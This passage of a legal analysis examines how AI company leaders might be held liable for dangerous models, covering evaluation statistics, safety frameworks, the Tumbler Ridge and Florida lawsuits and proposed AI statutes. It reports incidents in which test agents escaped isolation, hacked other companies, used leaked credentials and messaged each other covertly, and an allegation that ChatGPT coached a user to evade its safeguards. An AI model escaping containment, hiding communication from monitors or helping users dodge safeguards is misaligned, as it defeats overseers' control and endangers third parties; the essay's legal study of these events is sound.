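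A test is also called saturated once models get nearly full marks, because it can no longer show how much more they could do. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated by August 2026, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company may then be able to say only that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Staff might write this when they think the danger is likely, or when they have a small doubt that no available test can remove. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold in either case, so the designation alone does not show that any leader believed the model was dangerous, and a prosecutor would need the discussion behind it.

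Experts may disagree about where the threshold lies. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and two honest biologists could read the same results differently. Anthropic has acknowledged that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

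### How much one positive result should worry a leader

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those but also flags 20% of safe models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and the test flags 450 of them. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 safe ones. Of the 2,350 flagged models, 450, or about 19%, are dangerous.

Safe models are so common that the test flags more of them than dangerous ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is much lower than 90%. A leader who heard only that the test "catches 90% of dangerous models" might think the chance was 90%.

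A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag 405 of the 450 dangerous models that had already tested positive, and 380 of the 1,900 safe ones. A second positive result therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 52%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Results from independent tests | Chance that the model is dangerous |
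|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One negative | 0.7% |
| One positive | 19% |
| One positive, one negative | 3% |
| Two positive | 52% |
| Three positive, one negative | 37% |
| Three positive | 83% |

In the hypothetical release, the model crossed the company's threshold on three of four tests. If those tests were independent and of this quality, the chance that the model was dangerous was about 37%. That is high enough to alarm a careful executive, but the expert who reassured the chief executive in variant B could still say that the model was probably safe.

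The real uncertainty is greater because nobody knows the true figures. A food company can check its tests against many samples, but only a few frontier models exist, and nobody has a verified list of the dangerous ones. The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the company's previous model was just below the threshold, its staff might estimate a 30% chance that the next one would cross it, and a single positive result would then raise that to 66%. Lawyers for each side would choose different starting estimates, and neither side could prove its estimate was right.

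Tests of the same model are also rarely independent. If the same specialists wrote both sets of questions and overestimated how much book knowledge helps in a laboratory, both tests will have the same flaw. If their errors always coincide, the second positive adds nothing and the chance stays at 19%.

The number of tests also matters. A company that runs ten independent tests of this quality on a safe model has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, so a prosecutor who searched its files would usually find a warning. A company that retests a dangerous model has a better than even chance of at least one pass in seven attempts. A fair account of what a leader knew has to include all the tests and the order in which she learned of them.

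Perrier proposes that courts treat a company as knowing something only if the procedure behind the belief is demonstrably reliable, and compares this to how American courts consider error rates in scientific evidence. Few AI evaluations would prove knowledge by that standard. A company could then avoid being treated as knowing anything by never checking how accurate its tests were, but Perrier counts the failure to check as a fault in itself.

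### Whether 19% is a substantial risk

Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the prosecutor has to specify the risk. If a statute made it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous model, the relevant figure would be the 19% chance that the model is dangerous. Few juries would hesitate to call that substantial, since hardly anyone would drive a car with a one-in-five chance that its brakes had failed.

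In a manslaughter case, the relevant risk is that somebody will die. A dangerous model kills people only if an attacker obtains it, defeats the safeguards and completes the remaining steps. If the chance of all that is one in 200, a 19% chance that the model is dangerous means about a one in 1,000 chance that somebody dies. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is about ten deaths, as in the earlier example of the head of safety's estimate. The same test result therefore supports a charge about the release much better than a charge about the deaths.

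A jury could still call the smaller figure substantial, much as regulators of dams and nuclear plants take very unlikely disasters seriously. But a criminal charge requires that the leader was aware of the risk, and she may never have multiplied the probabilities. A memo that set out the chain from test result to expected deaths would prove her awareness. A score alone might leave her believing that an attack was practically impossible.

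Expected benefits affect whether the risk was justifiable. Suppose that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 100 lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about twelve deaths, slightly more than the ten expected from an immediate release, even if the delay removed the danger entirely. On these figures, a chief executive could argue that releasing the model was the humane choice. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends civil negligence as the main rule for AI developers partly because it counts benefits to outsiders in this way.

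A jury might still reject the argument. Estimates of lives saved by future research are easy to inflate, and the people an attack would endanger never agreed to the risk, unlike a surgeon's patient. Suppose the chief executive could also have run another independent test in a week, released the model if the result was negative, and otherwise waited out the six weeks. By the same arithmetic, the expected loss would have been about six lives, compared with ten for releasing at once and twelve for waiting the full six weeks. A leader who had time to resolve the doubt and did not will therefore find her decision hard to justify, even if the model's benefits were real.

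### What reaches the leader

These calculations assume that the leader had the full results. In practice, testers write a long report, a committee reads a shorter one, and the leader may see a single slide. "The model crossed our threshold on three of four tests" can become "results were mixed". The leader may therefore hold a wrong belief even if everyone who shortened the text was honest.

AI assistants add another source of error. Perrier describes a company's AI search as a series of steps, such as finding a document, summarising it and checking the answer, and multiplies their success rates. If three such steps each fail 10% of the time, independently, the final answer is wrong about 27% of the time. An executive who asked such an assistant about the biology results could honestly believe a false answer, although relying on an unchecked tool might be negligent.

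METR (2026) found a small example when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used its models and counted one missing answer as negative. According to METR's updated review, the sample was only 16 people, so that answer made up more than 6% of it. The survey was the main support for Anthropic's conclusion because most of the company's tests were saturated.

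METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it. So Anthropic's leaders had been right about the risk, but METR considered the evidence they had relied on inadequate. A claim about their state of mind would have to depend on the evidence they had in February, not on what anyone learned later.

Leaders also rely on reports about safeguards, and those reports can be wrong for a long time. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that was supposed to limit help with chemical and biological weapons by screening for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. A leader who approved a release during those months might have known the model was capable of harm but sincerely believed the classifier was blocking it. That belief would be a good defense to a charge of recklessness, but a shareholder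 would ask why nobody had checked the classifier.

### A threshold the company set itself

A company's own framework can fill some of these gaps. If a leader approved a document that describes a certain ability as dangerous enough to stop a release, she cannot easily claim that she didn't understand the significance of a result at that level. The framework is also useful evidence of how a careful company would respond, because the company wrote it before it had a particular product to sell.

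A threshold policy's value as evidence of what a leader knew depends on who approved the policy and what the threshold was for. An executive who joined recently may not have read it. Companies set some thresholds low, as early warnings, so that they have time to prepare. Crossing one of these means that the company should start preparing, so a leader who knew of the crossing did not necessarily know that anyone was in danger.

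A prosecutor would also have to establish which version of the company's safety framework applied when the leader made her decision. Anthropic's list of framework versions and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) show that the company put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, including one in May that revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The reasons for a change could be more revealing than the breach itself, especially if the company raised a threshold soon after a model had crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or sidestep a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway.

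Defence lawyers have a serious objection to this use of frameworks. A company that promises more than the law requires gives its opponents a stricter standard to use against it than a company that promises nothing. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and thresholds would give them another reason to stay quiet. Anthropic (2026) described its framework as "voluntary" when it released version 3.0, and its lawyers could argue that courts should not hold a voluntary promise against the company that made it.

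The Indiana Supreme Court accepted a version of this objection in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that breaking the store's own safety rules was evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands and that the law should encourage this. The jury could learn the store's rules, but had to judge Wal-Mart by what a reasonable business would do.

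This reasoning protects a company against negligence claims better than it protects a leader against claims of recklessness. Wal-Mart's opinion of its own duties was irrelevant because negligence is judged by an outside standard. But recklessness depends on what the defendant was aware of, and her company's statement that a certain ability is dangerous bears directly on that. A jury could use the framework to decide what she knew without treating every promise in it as a legal minimum.

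A company that sets no thresholds can still be liable. Even if that practice is common, it can fall short of reasonable care, and a jury could compare the company with rivals that have thresholds. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can reduce a careful company's liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers from the nuclear industry said much the same. A leader who followed a sensible framework and got an unlucky result would want the framework in evidence. The objection is strongest for a company that sets a strict threshold, misses it slightly, and then looks worse in court than a vaguer competitor.

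### Anthropic's August risk report

A difference between a company's private and public assessments can be better evidence of what its leaders believed than an evaluation score. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

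METR read the private version and, Brinsa writes, calculated from it that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

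Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

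The private text is valuable to a lawyer because it shows that its writer had considered the possibility of exceeding two. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A claimant could argue that the public wording left out a doubt the company had written down. But while Pentalpha hid the awkward fact from its own lawyer, Anthropic had given the fuller version to an outside evaluator that was free to criticise it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive.

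The number was also so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is a poor basis for calling anybody dishonest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said publicly that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

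METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. On this evidence, even a leader who knew that the models had crossed the threshold would not have known of a substantial danger to life. A court would need more evidence than the public has seen, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the details could help rivals go faster. A claimant would have to persuade a judge to order Anthropic to disclose them.

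### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had isolated the models from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They also used login credentials that other organisations had accidentally exposed. An unreleased research model did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. OpenAI says it did not intend any of it and the models were trying to solve the test.

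The technical report lists two earlier signs. In May, agents used Artifactory, an internal system for storing software, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They later escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reported that the agents had exchanged messages undetected for months.

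The date OpenAI found out is less clear. The technical report says the company detected and investigated unexpected behaviour, while according to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Both could be true if staff saw something odd on their own systems before they knew another company was affected. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) covered the public disclosure on 22 July, and TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* placed the attack in the previous week.

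The earlier signs prove a leader's awareness only if somebody understood them at the time and told her, however damning they look in the list that OpenAI compiled afterwards. If nobody detected the messages in May, they are not evidence of what anyone knew then. Staff must have noticed the July outage, but might have taken it for an ordinary fault. OpenAI also argues that communication between agents is not dangerous in itself. A prosecutor would need to establish when an engineer first connected the outage with the agents, and whether anyone passed that explanation on to more senior staff.

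The evidence would better support a claim about oversight. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A shareholder could ask why the company did not use that monitoring on its most capable unreleased model while some safeguards were off. OpenAI's conclusion makes it harder to argue that nobody could have detected the problem, though it does not prove bad faith.

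Soon afterwards, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety laboratory both revealed more escapes on the same day in August (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent faked identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website. After these disclosures, leaders at any frontier company would struggle to say that they had never heard of this kind of failure.

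OpenAI's own leaders had a more specific warning by then. When another agent reached the internet on 20 September, the safety case for that run was still based on the assumption that it could not. The leaders could point to the repairs and new monitoring they had ordered since July, and an honest belief that these had worked would count against recklessness. But they could no longer say that they had not imagined an escape during testing.

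## Lawsuits and investigations that name AI company leaders

By December 2026, several plaintiffs had sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. They include survivors of a school shooting in Canada, victims' families, the government of British Columbia and the state of Florida. Their suits mostly concern ChatGPT's exchanges with users and what OpenAI did about them, not dangerous-capability evaluations. The suits are still useful for understanding how a leader might be held liable for ignoring a test result, because the plaintiffs have to connect one person at the top of a large AI company with harm that somebody else carried out.

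### Taking part in the wrong

The suits rely on consumer-protection statutes and on tort law, the civil law of wrongs such as negligence and fraud. Under the personal-participation rule, an officer is liable for a tort she took part in, directed or authorised, even if she was doing her job. She is not liable merely because she holds office in a company that did wrong. For example, a delivery driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable alongside his employer, and a manager who ordered him to drive for twenty hours without rest is liable too.

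California's leading case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), involved the board of a housing association. A resident had put up outdoor lights after a burglary, and the board ordered her to remove them. On the first night without them, an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually. She had to show that a director took part in the decision, or knew or should have known of a hazard under the board's control and carelessly failed to deal with it. She also had to show that a prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

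The personal-participation rule determines whose conduct can create liability, but how much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on the tort. Negligence requires only carelessness, so an injured outsider can sue a leader for a lesser fault than a Delaware shareholder, who usually has to prove bad faith. The court in *Frances T.* also held that the business judgment rule does not protect directors from claims by people they have carelessly injured. The company may still reimburse the leader.

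In the hypothetical release, the chief executive clearly took part in the decision if she overrode the memo (variant A) or preferred a reassuring expert (variant B). In variant B, her honest belief would not defeat a negligence claim, because a jury could find that a careful executive would not have believed the expert. If she had told staff not to send her such results (variant C), a claimant could sue over that instruction. If no channel existed for warnings to reach her (variant D), she decided nothing about the warning, and the claimant would have to show that she should have known of the hazard. Variant D is again the hardest case for a claimant to win, because some states' courts are reluctant to hold officers liable to outsiders for merely failing to act.

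### The warning about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated safeguards had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had examined it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. In spring 2026 Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" about the failure to alert police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

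British Columbia's complaint alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province blames Altman by name, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

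Other plaintiffs instead blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for blocking the referral, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies those claims. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that the company's investigators recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation.

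These accounts could all be true if several people were involved in the refusal, but the differences between them matter a great deal under the personal-participation rule. Altman took part if he approved advice from Lehane's team against a referral, but not if the team made the decision and he never heard of it. An allegation that "leadership" refused does not identify who took part.

In a motion on 6 December, OpenAI said Altman was not involved and denied that the company was protecting its valuation, its public image or a planned share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In February, OpenAI had told Canadian officials that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time for contacting the police.

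Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees may have recommended a referral, since they can urge one that the written policy does not require. But if the reviewers applied the policy correctly, the plaintiffs' better argument may be that the threshold was too high. They would then have to find out who set it, which may not be the person who refused the referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use such a change to prove that the old criteria were careless, because courts do not want to discourage companies from improving safety.

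### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

Even a leader who personally refused to call the police is liable in negligence only if the leader owed the victims a legal duty. American law does not generally require people to warn others about a third person's plans. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But in 1980 it refused to hold a county liable for releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then did so, because the county could not have warned any particular victim.

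In its December motion, OpenAI noted that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff, which could support a similar argument. In another case, over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company has argued directly that it had no duty to warn. It also said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

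The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can reply that they wanted one call to the police, which does not require knowing the victims' names. They can also argue that OpenAI's own product made the danger worse. Stacey alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. OpenAI answers that the model declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged people to seek professional help in over 500 messages. If the jury accepted Stacey's account, the case would be partly about something OpenAI did, and the lack of a general duty to warn would matter less. But much of that conduct came after the June 2025 decision, so it would not show that whoever refused the referral was careless.

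California law may not apply. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September anyway. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States.

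On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, with redactions for guidance on weapons and explosives. Stacey filed an amended complaint on 8 December, and the court is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI or Altman is liable. The logs may show how dangerous the shooter seemed, but to show what Altman knew in June 2025, the plaintiffs need internal messages about the referral or testimony from the people who discussed it.

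### A dangerous user and a dangerous model

The June 2025 warning was about one user, whereas an evaluation result describes what a model could do for anybody, but both follow much the same path inside the company. Staff notice a danger, compare it with the company's own threshold and recommend something inconvenient to people with more authority. In either case, a plaintiff would look for the recommendation, the reply and who sent it.

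The Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations had already alarmed OpenAI's staff, so her violence was easier to foresee than an attack by an unknown member of the public. But the plaintiffs are suing largely over a failure to call the police. Releasing a model after a bad test is an act, and negligence law already expects people to take care that their own acts do not injure others. Victims of a biological attack would therefore probably have less trouble establishing a duty, but more trouble proving that the company could foresee the attack and that the release caused it.

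Calling the police about one account is also much less disruptive than delaying a model for six weeks. Reporting every similar account would be more serious, since most people who write about violence never commit any, and the police would visit some of them. A jury that knew the outcome might underrate that harm, just as it might underrate the benefits of a model that somebody later misused.

### Florida's case against Altman

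On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Altman and five OpenAI entities in a state court in Highlands County. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) calls naming the chief executive an unusual escalation. The state argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, including addiction, self-harm and violence. Altman is a defendant because he allegedly directed the design, safety policies and deployment decisions himself, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) calls his conduct reckless and wilful.

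The suit has ten counts. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The counts require very different degrees of fault.

| Claim | Fault that Florida must prove | What it must connect to Altman |
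|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | For civil penalties, the defendant knew or should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive | He took part in the practice, or perhaps had authority to control it |
| Negligence | Carelessness | A careless decision of his own |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of a clear danger | A warning, or other evidence that he was aware of the danger |
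| Strict product liability | None, if the product was defective | He counts as a maker or seller, which an officer usually does not |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The speaker knew that the statement was false | A false statement that he made or approved |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with public health or safety | His own contribution to it |

The trade-practices counts may be the most dangerous for Altman. Florida's statute reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, but it defines "wilful" to include violations the defendant should have recognised. Some oversight failures can therefore be penalised as wilful even without conscious disregard. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000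 Florida users as one violation each, the maximum civil penalty would be $1 billion.

The product-liability counts look weaker. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

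Florida also has to show that its courts have power over Altman, who works in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), which concerned an attack at a 7-Eleven shop, the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no power over the chain's president because he had acted only in his job, from another state. The court noted an exception for officers who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct, which gives Florida a reason to accuse Altman of fraud as well as carelessness. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs avoided this problem by suing in California.

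OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues.

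*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and prevent the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. His evidence includes the July attack on Hugging Face and an agent's access to a portal for Australian health statistics. He also uses OpenAI's public support for regulation against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." His request covers Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

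Naming him may make little difference to the injunction, because an order against a company normally binds its officers once they know about it. It could matter if he left to start another company. An injunction would make a later case against any OpenAI leader much simpler, because the judge would not need to decide how likely a disaster had been. If a court had forbidden training without a specified safeguard, a leader who knew of the order and went ahead anyway could be held in contempt of court and fined or jailed.

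### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is also investigating OpenAI for possible crimes. The Florida Attorney General's Office said on 1 June that state prosecutors had opened the investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting, in which two people died. The office described the investigation as ongoing. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still referred only to possible charges.

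To convict a company leader of helping Ikner to murder, prosecutors would have to prove that she intended the crime, which seems hopeless. Florida's manslaughter law is more promising because it covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". The standard jury instruction describes this as an utter disregard for the safety of others, but it also covers someone who reasonably should have known that her conduct was likely to cause death or serious injury. Florida prosecutors might therefore not have to prove that the leader was aware of the risk, as they would under the Model Penal Code's definition of manslaughter.

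The prosecutor would still need to connect the leader with the death. Chat logs record what a user and a model wrote to each other, but a chief executive ordinarily doesn't read them. A stronger case would need something like a test report showing that ChatGPT helped people who talked about shooting strangers, and a decision by the leader not to change the product.

### Suing the companies alone

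In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several executives but names none as a defendant. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

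The nonprofits use these remarks to show what the companies knew, since courts generally attribute to a company what its senior officers learn in their work. Because the remarks concern AI in general and not a particular model, they would be poor evidence against Altman or Amodei personally.

The nonprofits also have little need to sue an individual. They want an injunction, and California's Unfair Competition Law does not generally require proof of intent. The law does not let private plaintiffs recover damages, so adding a wealthy executive would bring them no money. California's attorney general also named no leader when he sued OpenAI over the July attack.

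Plaintiffs seeking damages have differed on whether to name Altman, even over the same shooting. Two of the suits about the Florida State University attack are in the same federal court. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names Altman. Joshi's *Complaint*, filed for the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the attack, names eleven OpenAI entities and Ikner but no executive. A plaintiff who leaves Altman out gives up little money and does not have to prove what he personally did.

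### Evidence that reaches an individual

Plaintiffs who name a leader in federal court must allege specific facts about that leader before they can demand the company's internal documents. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a man detained by the government after the attacks of 11 September 2001 sued the former attorney general, calling him the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy. The US Supreme Court held that this label was not enough without facts to make it plausible. Florida's allegation that Altman directed safety policy would, if it stood alone, be open to the same objection in federal court. British Columbia's allegation is more specific because it describes one recommendation and a refusal.

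That allegation relies on what whistleblowers told a newspaper. A plaintiff can use press reports to start a case, but at trial a jury would normally have to hear from someone who was in the discussion or see the messages. Altman's apology, which he wrote after the shooting about a failure by the company, does not establish that he knew of the account when OpenAI banned it.

Naming the chief executive can make this evidence easier to get. American courts often protect senior executives from questioning under oath unless they have first-hand knowledge of the dispute, but a defendant accused of making the decision has a harder time claiming that protection. Companies may also keep documents longer than they otherwise would. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

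Proof of a leader's involvement can also increase what the company has to pay. In California, a jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation if the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, or authorised or approved the conduct. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some survivors allege OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. They can win compensation for negligence without proving that allegation. To win punitive damages from the company under California law, they would have to prove something very similar and show that a senior person made the decision.

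The internal messages could also help Altman. If they show that a reviewer applied the written threshold and a mid-level manager agreed, the plaintiffs could still sue OpenAI over a careless policy. But their case against Altman would depend on whether he wrote or approved that policy, or knew it was failing.

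## Proposed offences and liability rules for AI companies and their leaders

The people suing Altman have to rely on laws written for other purposes. In 2026, American lawmakers proposed several rules specifically for AI. Federal bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence as an alternative to law professor Mihailis Diamantis's plan for courts to treat a company's AI much like an employee.

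| Proposal | Whom it reaches | State of mind | Trigger | Defence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents | Operator: knowledge or recklessness, depending on the reading. Developer: had reason to know that the agent could hack | Hacking by an agent | For developers, reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil liability under federal hacking law |
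| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Companies and individuals | Not given in the sponsors' summary | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause | Not given in the summary | Up to 20 years in prison; companies dissolved |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | Technology companies | For the legislature to set | An AI product aids or abets a crime | For the legislature to set | Criminal penalties |
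| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Probably carelessness | Failing to design against catastrophic risks | A company can challenge a blocked release in court | Government can block the release; the rest is under negotiation |
| GUARD Act | Companies that make or offer chatbots | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Offering a chatbot that poses certain risks to minors | An honest belief that the risk did not exist | Criminal penalties |
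| Slabe's offence | The company | None that the prosecutor must prove | Serious harm by an AI system | Reasonable precautions, which the company must prove | Conviction and court orders, such as withdrawing a model |
| Diamantis's rule | The company | Whatever the crime requires, inferred from the AI's conduct | The AI does something that would be a crime if an employee did it | The usual defences to that crime | The usual penalty for that crime |

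### Hacking by AI agents

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

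Some lawyers think that repeated incidents change this. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity attorney, argued to Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could claim it did not know they could. This is a good argument for finding recklessness. It is a weaker argument for finding that a leader committed the existing offence, because she may know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that hers are doing so now.

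Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to close this gap, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

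The operator rule is hard to interpret because courts have not treated software as having a state of mind, so an agent cannot be reckless in the usual legal sense. If operators only have to know that they are running the agent, they could be liable for an accident they had no reason to expect. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) instead describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage, which a prosecutor could hardly ever prove. Hawley seems to have had human recklessness in mind, since he said before introducing the bill that it would cover firms that recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

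The developer rule is an oversight-failure standard, since "had reason to know" covers a company that should have known but did not. This element would be easy to prove for the most capable models. For example, OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so it could not deny knowing that the model can hack. The trial would be about the safeguards, and a memo asking for better ones would be important evidence.

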